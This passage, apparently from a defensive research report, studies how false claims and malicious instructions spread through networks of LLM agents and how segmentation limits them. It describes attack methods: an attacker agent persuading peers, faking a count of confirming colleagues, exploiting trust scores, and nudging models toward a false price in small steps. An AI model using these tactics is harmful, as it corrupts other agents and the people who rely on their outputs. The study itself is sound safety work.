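Carrying the price across takes three links: from 0 to 500, from 1 to 500, and from 1 to 501. Agent 500 then has two sources and adopts the price, after which agent 501 hears it from agents 1 and 500. The price then spreads in both directions, and the total time falls to about 250 rounds. Centola and Macy call the number of links between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. For a threshold of *a* sources, the bridge must be at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links wide, which is three links for two sources and 15 for five. Three links placed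 at random on a large ring will almost never form such a bridge.

The Watts–Strogatz procedure creates a second difficulty because it moves links instead of adding them. On this ring the local bridges are exactly three links wide, and the price needs all three to spread. One missing link stops the price at that point, and two missing links in different places can protect all the agents between them. If each agent has ten neighbours, the local bridges are 15 links wide and 12 of those are spare, so the price can still spread after a good deal of rewiring. But if agents need more than half of their neighbours to agree, the price cannot travel round a ring however many neighbours they have.

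Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 members on a grid with eight neighbours each. At a threshold of two, a few random links made no difference and a moderate number sped up the spread. Once about a tenth of the links were random, the contagion almost always failed. In a network with hubs, it failed after only about one link in a thousand had moved. A hub with a hundred links is only one source for each of its neighbours. An orchestrator may be an exception, because its workers probably act on its instructions without needing a second source.

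### Rare adoptions after a single contact

These results depend on a strict threshold, below which nobody adopts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption slightly. In its model, two sources always persuade a member, and one source does so with a small probability q in each round. The paper compares the ring above with one on which each member keeps only its nearest neighbour on either side and has two random links on average.

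With a strict threshold, the price would soon get stuck on the second ring. With occasional adoptions from one source, it spreads slowly until the affected stretch is about √n agents long, or 32 in a company of 1,000. Those 32 agents have about 64 random links, which make about 2,000 pairs, and each pair has roughly one chance in 1,000 of ending at the same agent. About two distant agents therefore hear the price from two sources, through a pair of random links, and adopt it.

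Eckles and colleagues proved that in very large networks, spread is faster on the ring with random links whenever q is far above 1/√n. For 1,000 agents, 1/√n is about 0.03, though the theorem gives no exact cut-off at this size. They also simulated spread on five sets of real social networks, including Chinese villages and the Facebook networks of American colleges, with q = 0.05. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the links shortened the average time to reach 90 per cent of members in every set. Spread was also faster when they added random links than when they added links between people who already had a friend in common.

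The two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what happens after adoption. Centola and Macy also tested chance adoption, but members in their model reconsidered every round, and those with only one source tended to drop the behaviour again. The proof by Eckles and colleagues requires that members rarely drop the behaviour. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* likewise finds that even a low chance of adoption after one contact favours random networks, but the outcome also depends on how often people switch back and how soon they stop influencing others.

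Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, tested cases between these positions by varying the chance of adoption below the threshold and the chance above it on clustered and random networks. Random links reach more members, while clustered links give each member more support. For example, three neighbouring adopters with six links each reach 14 others in the first round on a random network but only six on a clustered one. Even under the conditions that suited them best, clustered networks spread the behaviour at least 5 per cent farther than random ones in only 22 per cent of the combinations of the two chances. In those combinations, the chance of adoption was close to zero below the threshold and close to certainty above it.

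The useful measurements for a company are therefore how often an agent accepts a claim from one source and how often it later drops that claim.

### How many agreeing peers change a model's answer

Several groups have measured the first of these by telling a language model how many of its peers hold a view and asking for its own. The chance that the model adopts the view usually rises with the number of peers along an S-shaped curve, but the position of the steep part varies widely. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave models a previous answer on subjects such as green energy and told them how many of ten peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent disagreed, but GPT-4o-mini did so when only a minority disagreed. If 70 per cent were a strict threshold, a view could not spread round any ring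 of Gemini agents.

The threshold also depends on the claim and on who makes it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model cannot check. The threshold was the number of peers out of ten at which the model became more likely than not to adopt the forecast. For Mistral-7B, it was 2.1 for a plausible temperature and 9.9 for an implausible one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the threshold for a plausible forecast was three when the peers were described as experts and 9.4 when they were described as unreliable. Instructions had an even larger effect. One peer was enough for the Qwen agent to adopt any forecast when the prompt described the agent as credulous, but ten were not enough when the prompt described it as hardened and sceptical.

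The number of sources an agent needs also depends on how many contacts it has. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested whether a small Mistral model would share political posts. When two of its ten contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared the post 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven contacts had shared it. Agents with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18, which is more sources but a smaller proportion of their contacts.

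The same model could produce either kind of contagion, depending on the post. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared the one on gun rights 82 per cent of the time and each of the other three no more than 23 per cent of the time. On a network of 1,000 agents with two links each on average, the gun post spread from about 1.6 per cent of agents to 73 per cent. The final reach of the other posts grew gradually with the number of agents that started them. The prompt told the agents to maximise engagement, so they may have shared posts that they would not have accepted as true.

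Peers are less likely to change a model's answer when the model can work it out for itself. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions that had one correct answer and showed them seven peers giving the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time, and 6.7 per cent when told to reason first. When the prompt described both the model and its peers as AI assistants, the rate was 17.4 per cent. Adding one correct peer from the model's own group hardly changed how often it followed a wrong majority of that group. In Asch's experiments with people, by contrast, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

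More peers do not always have more influence. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a test of models in group discussions, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to three. But in another of its tests, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when the majority shrank from six to five. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers often had no more effect than five. All the frontier models in that study conformed, but mainly to answers close to their own and almost never to distant ones. The paper therefore suggests that an attacker would do better to move a model in small steps. For example, an agent that expects to pay $41 might reject $14 but accept $39, and later $37.

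Most of these models are small or old, so their exact thresholds are weak evidence about the agents a company would use now. Models may need less persuasion than people. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) estimated the share of others that must adopt a new policy or technology before an agent does, and found it lower for artificial agents than for human subjects.

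### Clustering and lasting belief among agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether agents spread claims farther on clustered networks, as a strict threshold predicts. They placed 30 Qwen agents on Watts–Strogatz networks and chose a forecast that spread only some of the time. On average it reached 67 per cent of the agents on the clustered ring and 43 per cent on the nearly random network. The gap was smaller with Mistral agents, at 83 per cent and 65 per cent. These results support Centola and Macy, but the agents almost never adopted this claim without reinforcement, which is the condition that most favours their theory. The gun post, by contrast, needed little reinforcement. The 5 per cent chance that Eckles and colleagues used in their simulations is also well below the 23 per cent maximum for the other posts.

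Once agents had adopted a forecast, they rarely gave it up. In another experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that permanently believed the forecast until all the others believed it too, then gradually removed the added agents. The others still believed the forecast after all the added agents were gone. This persistence allows long links to speed up a complex contagion. An agent whose context is cleared between tasks may behave differently, because it would have no record of having held the belief.

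### Overturning a settled convention

A faulty agent has a harder time swaying a population that has already agreed on something else. Passaro and colleagues studied this with the naming game, in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent chooses its word based on its memory of its last five meetings. They simulated the agents with policies extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 rather than running the models live. Each policy lists the probability of each word for every possible memory, which made it practical to simulate 10,000 agents with 11 pairs of words.

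A committed group of agents always produced one word, while all the other agents began with the other word. The critical share is the smallest committed group, as a share of all agents, that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median critical share over all models, word pairs and directions of change, for two networks with different distributions of links.

| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal numbers of links | Nearly equal numbers of links |
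|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

On the unequal network, the median number of hubs needed to spread the fault was about 260, or 2.6 per cent of agents (3 per cent when rounded). Roughly as many agents had 36 links or more. Starting with hubs instead of random agents cut the number needed to a sixth, but one agent was still far too few in the typical case. In every condition, starting with hubs required the fewest agents or tied for the fewest.

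The thresholds vary widely between words, which the medians don't show. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could make the Llama population abandon its less preferred word. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the starting convention collapsed without any committed agents. In 27 others, at least 95 per cent of the population had to be committed. A single agent can therefore change a whole population's convention if the model already favours the alternative, because the existing convention is then not very stable to begin with.

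Limiting each agent to four links made the convention easier to overturn in the Phi-4 population but harder in the Llama population. When the committed agents were placed at random and pushed against the preferred word, they had to make up 29 per cent of the Phi-4 population if everyone could meet everyone, but only 13 per cent if each agent had four links. For Llama, the median share needed rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

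These percentages do not measure how easily a false report spreads. All four models are old by late 2026. Neither word in a pair is true or false, and an agent in the game gains by matching its partner, whereas a bookkeeping agent should keep the correct price even if every colleague has the wrong one. The game is also not strictly a complex contagion, because an agent remembers the outcomes of its meetings but not who its partners were, so one persistent neighbour could supply several of the five memories.

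### Which faults need only one source

Premise 4 holds for some faults but not others. The table sorts the faults by what an agent would probably need before passing them on.

| Fault | Sources probably needed | Effect of a single shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious instruction that the agent obeys | One | Can start the fault in a distant group |
| A corrupted file or wrong figure that the agent has no reason to doubt | One | Can start the fault in a distant group |
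| A claim that conflicts with the agent's own evidence | Several, and sometimes no number is enough | Little, unless agents occasionally accept one source |
| A change to a settled convention | Repeated contact, usually with many committed agents | Little, unless the model prefers the alternative |

The first two rows are based on different evidence from the others, because the studies of peer pressure tested opinions, forecasts and answers, not instructions or files. One agent's message was enough to affect others in both the prompt-infection attack and the AI Village's search for a mailing list that didn't exist.

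One fault can belong in two rows. A stock-planning agent that has no other price for the heating element will probably use the $14 the first time it sees it. A bookkeeping agent that has last month's invoice for $41 has a reason to doubt the $14 and may reject it even after several other agents repeat it. The threshold depends on both the agent and the claim, so a company cannot assign one number to its whole deployment.

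A high threshold also doesn't guarantee that several agents have made the mistake independently. For example, two support agents might copy the $14 from the price file and mention it to the bookkeeping agent, which also reads the file. The bookkeeping agent then has three apparent sources, all of which go back to one misread quotation. A shared file can thus supply the wide bridge that a complex contagion needs.

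A dishonest agent might not need the file. In the experiments of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, Banerjee and Moghaddas, and Baumann and Starnini, the model received only a count of the peers who agreed, not the peers' messages. If models give the same weight to a count reported by another agent, a compromised agent could supply all the support it needs over one link by writing that nine of ten colleagues have confirmed the price. The experiments did not test this, because the count came from the researchers' own prompt. An agent that checks who confirmed the price, and where each of them got it, would be harder to fool.

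## Experiments with a faulty agent placed in a network

Most of the peer-pressure studies gave a model a count of its peers and asked what it would do. Researchers have also tested the argument more directly by connecting several agents in chains, rings, stars and complete graphs, making one agent insist on something false, and counting how many of the others repeat it. If short paths make a deployment vulnerable, more agents should repeat the false claim when the faulty agent is closer to the rest.

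### Five layouts with one attacker

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected six copies of GPT-4o-mini and instructed one, the attacker, to give wrong answers and argue for them. Each agent first answered a question alone. It then repeatedly read its neighbours' answers and reasons and answered again, for ten answers in total. The questions were 153 true-or-false statements of fact, 127 multiple-choice questions of common sense and 113 maths problems. In one exchange, the attacker argued that "energy cannot be created or destroyed" was false because it left out that energy changes form. A normal agent that had correctly called the statement true agreed with the attacker by its fourth answer.

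Yu and colleagues also ran the same layouts without an attacker. The table shows by how many percentage points the attacker lowered the final accuracy of the other five agents. The attacker was at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star.

| Layout | Attacker's links | Average distance from attacker | Loss on facts | Loss on common sense | Loss on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
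| Chain | 1 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ring | 2 | 1.8 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Tree | 2 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Star with outer ring | 5 | 1.0 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Yu and colleagues call the fourth layout a star, but it seems to have extra links. They report an efficiency (the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents) of 0.833, whereas a plain star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667. Their values for efficiency and the hub's centrality both match a star whose five outer agents are also linked in a ring.

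On facts and common sense, the first four rows fit the idea that a closer attacker does more damage, but the complete graph does not. Its attacker is one hop from everyone, as in the star, yet it lowered accuracy on facts by only half as much, about the same as the attacker in the ring. One likely reason is that the extra links that bring the attacker close to everyone also bring each normal agent more correct answers, which compete with the attacker's. Each normal agent reads five others in the complete graph, four of them normal, compared with three in the star with an outer ring, two of them normal.

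This protection depends on the attacker being outnumbered. In the complete graph, the agents got 89 per cent of the maths problems right with no attackers, and the normal agents got 44 per cent right with five attackers. The chain did best for most of the numbers of attackers that Yu and colleagues tried.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether standard graph measures could predict the final accuracy, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Efficiency, which rises as paths get shorter, predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of −0.20 on facts, −0.40 on common sense and 0.80 on maths. The attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is high when its neighbours are themselves well connected, did much better on facts and common sense, at −0.90 on both, but had a correlation of only 0.10 on maths. A more central attacker should leave the other agents less accurate, so a negative correlation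 is expected, but Yu and colleagues count this measure as a failure because its average correlation is negative. Even −0.90 is weak evidence, though, because the test covered only five layouts.

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) stated in the abstract of its first version that networks with greater average distances from attackers were safer, but in the discussion that a smaller average distance was safer. Its evidence supports the abstract, since one agent was about ten points less accurate in the ring, where it was next to the attacker, than in the chain, where it was five hops away. However, that agent also had two links in the ring and one in the chain, so distance may not be the only cause of the difference. The published version makes neither claim.

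An appendix to the published paper has a cleaner comparison, which keeps the layout the same and moves only the attacker. On common-sense questions, moving the attacker from the centre of the star to the edge raised the other agents' final accuracy from 53.5 to 55.5 per cent. Moving it from the end of the chain to second place raised their accuracy from 65.4 to 67.5 per cent, even though this brought the attacker closer to the others on average and doubled its links. Each difference is only two or three questions out of 127, so neither result shows a clear effect of distance.

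The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the layout did. With Claude 3 Haiku, the normal agents ended up right on 28.6 per cent of the facts in the chain and 9.4 per cent in the star, compared with 84.2 and 66.8 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, a gap of more than 55 percentage points in each layout. The gap between the two layouts was less than 20 points for either model. The type of falsehood mattered too. GPT-4o-mini agents almost never accepted an attacker's prejudiced stereotype in any layout, whereas the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B agents on the same task fell from about 96 to about 70 per cent in all three layouts tested.

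### The same distance with different influence

A plain star gives a clearer comparison because its outer agents hear only from the hub. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) placed one attacker among six agents in a plain star or a complete graph. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, and 100 questions from each of two tests, one of common sense and one of choosing the right software tool. They measured attack success on the questions that all the normal agents ended up getting right when there was no attacker. It is the share of the normal agents' answers to those questions that started right but were wrong after ten rounds.

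| Attacker's position | Average distance from attacker | Average path in the layout | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.65 |
| Complete graph | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 1.8 | 1.67 | 0.24 |

The hub and the attacker in the complete graph are equally close to everyone, but the hub succeeded twice as often. The complete graph also has the shorter average path, so judging by path length, its attacker should have succeeded more often. The leaf's average distance to the other agents is nearly double that of the attacker in the complete graph, yet its attack success was only 0.09 lower. If the orchestrator at the appliance company insists that the heating element costs $14, its workers have nobody else to ask, whereas in a group chat several other members may answer that it costs $41.

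Abedini and colleagues explain the order with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a model of opinion change from sociology. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. When they fitted this model to the probabilities the agents reported, it explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the test.

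Suppose the attacker never changes its mind. Let N be the number of agents, ψ the weight that a normal agent finally gives to its peers as opposed to its own starting belief, and w the share of its attention to peers that goes to the attacker. The attacker's share of the group's average final belief is then:

- (1 + (N − 1)ψ) / N from the hub of a star;
- 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w))) in a complete graph;
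- 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))) from a leaf.

The first formula does not contain w because the hub is the only peer the leaves attend to. The third formula accounts for distance. It contains ψ² because the attacker has to persuade the hub before the hub can persuade the other leaves. For six agents with ψ = 0.5 and equal attention to all five peers (w = 0.2), the three shares are 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23. These are close to the measured success rates, although a share of belief is not the same as a share of changed answers.

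The contrast is much greater in larger networks. With 1,000 agents, ψ = 0.5 and equal attention, the hub still accounts for half of the final belief, but the attacker in the complete graph accounts for only about 0.2 per cent, despite being one hop from everyone. An attacker that kept a fifth of everyone's attention would account for about 17 per cent. The formulas apply to claims that agents weigh against what others tell them, but are a poor guide to instructions that agents simply obey, because one agent's disagreement would not cancel another's order.

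The effect of adding agents is less clear. Attacks generally succeeded less often as Abedini and colleagues increased the number of agents from four to eight. In the star network that Yu and colleagues tested, accuracy on facts rose from 66.8 per cent with five normal agents to 74.9 per cent with seven, then fell to 71.1 per cent with nine.

An agent's influence can also change while the network's links and path lengths stay the same. Abedini and colleagues attached a trust score to each message and told the agents to rely on it. Among GPT-OSS-120B agents, one attacker's success rate was 0.09 without the scores and 0.95 when it had gained an undeserved high score.

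### Removing links from a dense network

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with a network of six GPT-3.5 agents with a link between every pair, and removed links at random until only a chain was left. The links ran one way, so an agent could read answers only from agents that had answered before it. On 500 general-knowledge questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers forced one agent to give a wrong answer and recorded whether the group's final answer became wrong. Their measure of the wrong answer's effect on the final answer was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain than in the full network.

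The 19 per cent is a fall in a measure that adjusts for degree, not in the number of wrong answers. A changed answer counts as 1/√d if the faulty agent has d links. If every forced error had changed the final answer, the measure would have been 0.45 in the full network, where each agent has five links, and 0.80 in the chain. The chain scored lower even though its changed answers counted for more. If 19 per cent is a relative fall and every agent's error was equally likely to change the final answer, the unweighted rate of changed answers fell by about 55 per cent.

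Shen and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the group had got wrong. The full network made better use of that answer than the chain, by 10.5 per cent on the same measure. Overall accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links. Fewer links protected the group from one agent's mistake but made it harder for one agent to correct the others.

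Niu and colleagues did the opposite in their grok-4.3 test, adding links to a ring of six agents. The share of neighbours that adopted the false answer stayed at one-third because of the reliability scores. The false report scored 0.80, and the agents' own sources scored 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. The two agents whose sources scored below 0.80 therefore accepted the false report, the one at 0.80 said it was unsure, and the other three rejected it.

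In 12 of the 36 tasks, Niu and colleagues let the error spread until it stopped. It reached an average of 20 per cent of the other five agents in the ring, 33 per cent with four links each and 33 per cent in the complete graph. The last two figures match because 33 per cent was the maximum possible. Only two of the six agents would accept the report, so the error could spread to one other agent if it started at either of those two, and to two agents otherwise. This averages one-third of the other five over all six starting agents. In the ring, agents that rejected the report sometimes stood between the source and an agent that would have accepted it. Four links each gave the error a way round them, so shortening the average path further, from 1.2 hops to 1, did not increase its reach.

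### Spreading curves and rates per link

*From Spark to Fire* gives more information about timing. It describes an experiment in which researchers gave an outdated notice about a data source to the first agent in each of six common agent frameworks. In chains, the error moved forward one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to most of the workers as soon as the hub adopted it, and in one framework, LangGraph, it reached most agents by the second step. In meshes, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached almost every agent within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually had the error, even though some of those frameworks included agents assigned to review the others' work.

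In these runs, path length mainly affected when the error arrived, which can still matter for containment. When the researchers delayed a correction from the second step to the sixth, the average number of rounds already containing the error rose from 1.0 to 3.9. The $14 price is easier to correct before stock planning has based an order on it.

The study also fitted a spreading model to the share of agents affected over time. In each round, each affected neighbour of an unaffected agent independently passes the error on with probability β, and each affected agent drops the error with probability δ. An unaffected agent with m affected neighbours therefore adopts the error with probability 1 − (1 − β)^m.

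| Layout | Chance per link and round (β) | Chance of dropping the error (δ) | Share affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with side links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mesh had the lowest rate per link but one of the highest final shares. At a rate of 37 per cent per link, an agent with four affected neighbours has a 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84 per cent, chance of adopting the error in one round. The chain needed a much higher rate per link because most of its agents hear from only one other agent.

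Given these estimates, a transmission rate measured in one layout can't be assumed to hold in another. An agent that reads several messages may give each less weight, which would lower the rate per link in the mesh. The rates may also reflect other differences between the layouts, since the researchers inferred them from the overall curve and did not observe each link.

A second test in the same study compared starting positions in two star-shaped frameworks. Errors that began at the hub affected 100 per cent in both, while those that began at a worker affected 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. The gap is far larger than the one Yu and colleagues found in their star, probably because the outer agents in that star had other neighbours. In a plain star, a worker's claim can reach the other workers only through the hub, so it spreads no further if the hub rejects it.

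The CrewAI and LangGraph networks are both stars, but a persuasively worded false claim ended up in the final result of 32 to 52 per cent of CrewAI runs, depending on the task and wording, and 98 to 100 per cent of LangGraph runs. The number of hops therefore cannot account for the difference.

### Information that fades on the way

In all these experiments, the other agents had a reason to discuss the faulty agent's claim, but agents often lose ordinary details when they pass messages on. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted a unique code in one agent's input and looked for it in the output of agents farther along. Only exact matches counted, so a paraphrased detail was treated as lost. The score is how deep the code got, measured in layers, as a share of the layout's full depth. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 94 per cent, GPT-4.1 mini 80 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B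 63 per cent.

The layout explained between 7 and 40 per cent of the variation in how far codes travelled. Mazumder and colleagues trace the losses to agents that merge reports from several others and tend to leave out details found in only one report. In one example, a configuration agent specifies a verified software image and a security agent specifies another. The agent that combines their work produces a complete plan without the verified image. Linear chains have no merging step and lost much less.

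Merging seems to matter more than distance here, because long chains did not do worst, as they should have if a detail faded a little at every hop. Chains can still lose facts, as one did when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles. How much is lost probably depends on whether agents have to pass a detail on exactly or rewrite it. The comparison between layouts is also imperfect, because Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular layout. They balanced subject and difficulty, but an agent in a chain was still doing a different job from one that merged reports.

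Fading can protect a company or harm it. If one report gives the price as $14 and three give it as $41, the agent that combines them may drop the $14. But if most of the reports already give $14, the agent may drop a single correction in the same way. A false belief also fades less easily than a code. In a separate test, the researchers gave one agent a false fact, which influenced 18 per cent of later responses from GPT-4.1 mini, 21 per cent from Qwen and 40 per cent from Llama.

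Some studies count hops that need not correspond to links in the network. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and recorded the hops between each error and its visible symptom. They counted a hop each time the mistaken information was reused. If an agent relies five times on a wrong entry in its own notes, that counts as five hops, even though the error has not crossed a link. A median number of such hops therefore cannot be compared with an average path length.

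The results show how long an error can survive. The error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the symptom appeared after a further 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude annotated the runs, following a written protocol. The sample has the same limitation as the letters that reached Milgram's target. It contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch an error early and finish the task correctly.

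### What a matched test would hold fixed

Most of these experiments used between four and ten agents. With six agents, the longest possible path is five hops, and in every layout except the chain and the tree, no two agents are more than three hops apart. An experiment with six agents therefore cannot test a change as large as the one in the thousand-agent ring, where rewiring 78 links cut the average path from 50 hops to 7.4.

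Some research on self-spreading attacks uses very large populations of agents, but often without a fixed network. The best-known early example is *Agent Smith* (2024), whose title refers to a million agents. Niu and colleagues describe its agents as interacting in random pairs. If each agent meets one other per round, the number affected can at most double each time, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds. This speed limit applies when partners keep changing, and is of little use for predicting spread in a company where the purchasing agent exchanges files with the same ten agents every day.

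Another problem with the small experiments is that adding links changes several quantities at once, as Niu and colleagues point out about their own work. These quantities move closely together across their three layouts.

| Layout for six agents | Links per agent | Average path | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Four links each | 4 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |

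If an error spreads farther in the complete graph than in the ring, the reason could be shorter paths, more exposures or repeated exposure through shared neighbours. Niu and colleagues recommend comparing layouts with the same number of links. This would help but would not be enough, because the attacker's own number of links can still differ. In Yu and colleagues' study, the chain and the tree both have five links, but the attacker has one link in the chain and two in the tree.

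A matched test would hold constant the model, the tasks, the false claim, each agent's number of links and the number of messages each agent sends and reads. Researchers could rewire the network by swapping the ends of links. If A is linked to B and C to D, they would replace those links with A–D and C–B. All four agents would keep the same number of links, but the new links might lead to distant parts of the network.

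A hundred agents would be enough for a large difference in average path length. In a ring with each agent linked to two others on either side, the average is about 12.9 hops. Swaps could bring it down towards 3.3 hops, the lowest average possible with four links per agent. A faulty agent would still have four direct contacts and compete with as many other agents for each contact's attention.

Swapping links also breaks triangles, which lowers clustering. A third network could therefore swap links only between agents that are already close, so that clustering falls while paths stay long. Comparing all three networks would help separate the effect of distance from that of repeated exposure. Repeated exposure matters for claims that agents accept only after receiving them from several sources.

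The test would have to run for at least 25 rounds, because the farthest agents on the ring are 25 hops apart. With one response per agent per round, each run would take 2,500 model responses, about six times as many as Niu and colleagues used in their whole experiment. The researchers would need to record both when each agent first repeats the $14 price and how many agents ever repeat it. If only the times differ between the networks, shorter paths leave a company less time to react. If the total number of agents is also higher in the networks with shorter paths, shortcuts are spreading the price to agents it would otherwise never have reached.

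## How many links segmentation must cut, and how many exceptions undo it

Premise 5 assumes that nothing stops the fault on the way, and segmentation is the usual way to stop it. Its cost depends on how many links the company has to cut, and its effect on how many it leaves open. We can calculate both for simple networks.

Suppose the appliance company divides its 1,000 agents into 20 segments of 50. If no links connected the segments, a false price that started at one agent could reach at most 49 others, however short the paths within its segment.

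### The number of links to cut

The ring of 1,000 agents with five neighbours on each side has 5,000 local links, and 50 random shortcuts bring the total to 5,050. Splitting it into 20 segments of 50 neighbouring agents means cutting every link between segments. At each boundary, the last agent has links to five agents on the other side, the one before it has four, and so on down to one, which makes 15 links per boundary and 300 in all. A random shortcut has a 95 per cent chance of crossing between segments, because 950 of the 999 other agents are outside an agent's own segment, so about 48 of the 50 shortcuts must also be cut. Segmentation therefore removes about 348 links, or 7 per cent of the total.

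If the company's 5,000 links were random instead, isolating the segments would cut about 4,755 of them, or 95 per cent. The remaining 245 would leave each agent with half a link on average. About six agents in ten would have no links, so the company would have broken up its working groups as well as separating them.

| Segments | Agents in each | Links to cut, ring with 50 shortcuts | Links to cut, random network |
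|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 195 (4%) | 4,505 (90%) |
| 20 | 50 | 348 (7%) | 4,755 (95%) |
| 40 | 25 | 649 (13%) | 4,880 (98%) |

Segmentation cuts few links on the ring because the segments follow the existing links. If the company grouped the same agents by setup date instead, about 95 per cent of the ring's links would cross between segments too.

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated epidemics on a network between these extremes, with 50 small-world communities of 40 people each. Each person had on average eight links inside the community and two outside it, so isolating the communities would mean cutting 2,000 of the 10,000 links, or 20 per cent. A company with a map of its agents can find its own figure by counting the links that cross the proposed boundaries.

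### How few exceptions rejoin the segments

Some links between segments have to stay. For example, purchasing must tell bookkeeping what it has ordered. An exception here means any link between segments that the company leaves open, reopens later or overlooks.

In the worst case, transmission is certain, so a fault that enters a segment reaches all 50 of its agents and crosses every exception. The segments then behave like a network of 20 members linked by the exceptions. If the exceptions join random pairs of segments, this is a standard random network. Albert and Barabási describe how such a network changes abruptly when its members have an average of one link each. Below that point all the connected groups are small, and above it one group contains a fixed share of the members.

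Ten exceptions have 20 ends, or one per segment, so ten is the point at which large groups appear. That is about 3 per cent of the 348 links the company cut. Above this point, the share z of segments in the largest group solves the equation

z = 1 − exp(−dz),

where d is the average number of exceptions per segment. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, use the same equation for the size of a large epidemic. A segment stays out of the large group only if none of its exceptions leads there, and the chance of that is exp(−dz).

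| Exceptions | Average per segment (d) | Segments in the largest group | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | threshold | |
| 12 | 1.2 | 31% | 310 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 58% | 580 |
| 20 | 2 | 80% | 800 |
| 30 | 3 | 94% | 940 |

Going from ten exceptions to twenty therefore takes the company from the edge of safety to having most of its agents in one connected group. Fewer than ten also do some damage. With five, a fault reaches two segments on average and affects 100 agents instead of 50.

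These figures are approximations that assume many segments, and 20 is not many. Albert and Barabási estimate that the largest group at the threshold has roughly N^(2/3) of the N members. For 20 segments that is about seven segments, or 350 agents, so a company with exactly ten exceptions may already have a serious problem. Particular layouts will also differ from the average.

The placement of exceptions can matter more than their number. If the reporting segment has one exception to each of eight other segments, nine segments are joined, or 450 agents. Nineteen exceptions from the reporting segment would join all 20. A memory store that every segment can read and write also joins all 20, though the company's records may list it as a single exception.

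One-way exceptions are safer. When they are placed at random, the threshold is 20 instead of 10, because each segment needs an average of one outgoing exception to reach it.

Overlooked links are a particular problem on the ring, where 15 links cross each boundary. Suppose the company finds and cuts 95 per cent of the links between segments. The chance it has cut all 15 at a given boundary is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent, so more than half of the boundaries still have at least one open link. A fault could then spread through a stretch of about 3.3 neighbouring segments on average, even without using the two or three shortcuts the company also missed.

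Smaller segments allow more exceptions before large groups appear. With 40 segments of 25, this happens at 20 exceptions instead of 10, but the company has to cut about 300 more links on the ring. It will probably also receive more requests for exceptions, because more of its work crosses a boundary.

### Spread within segments and between them

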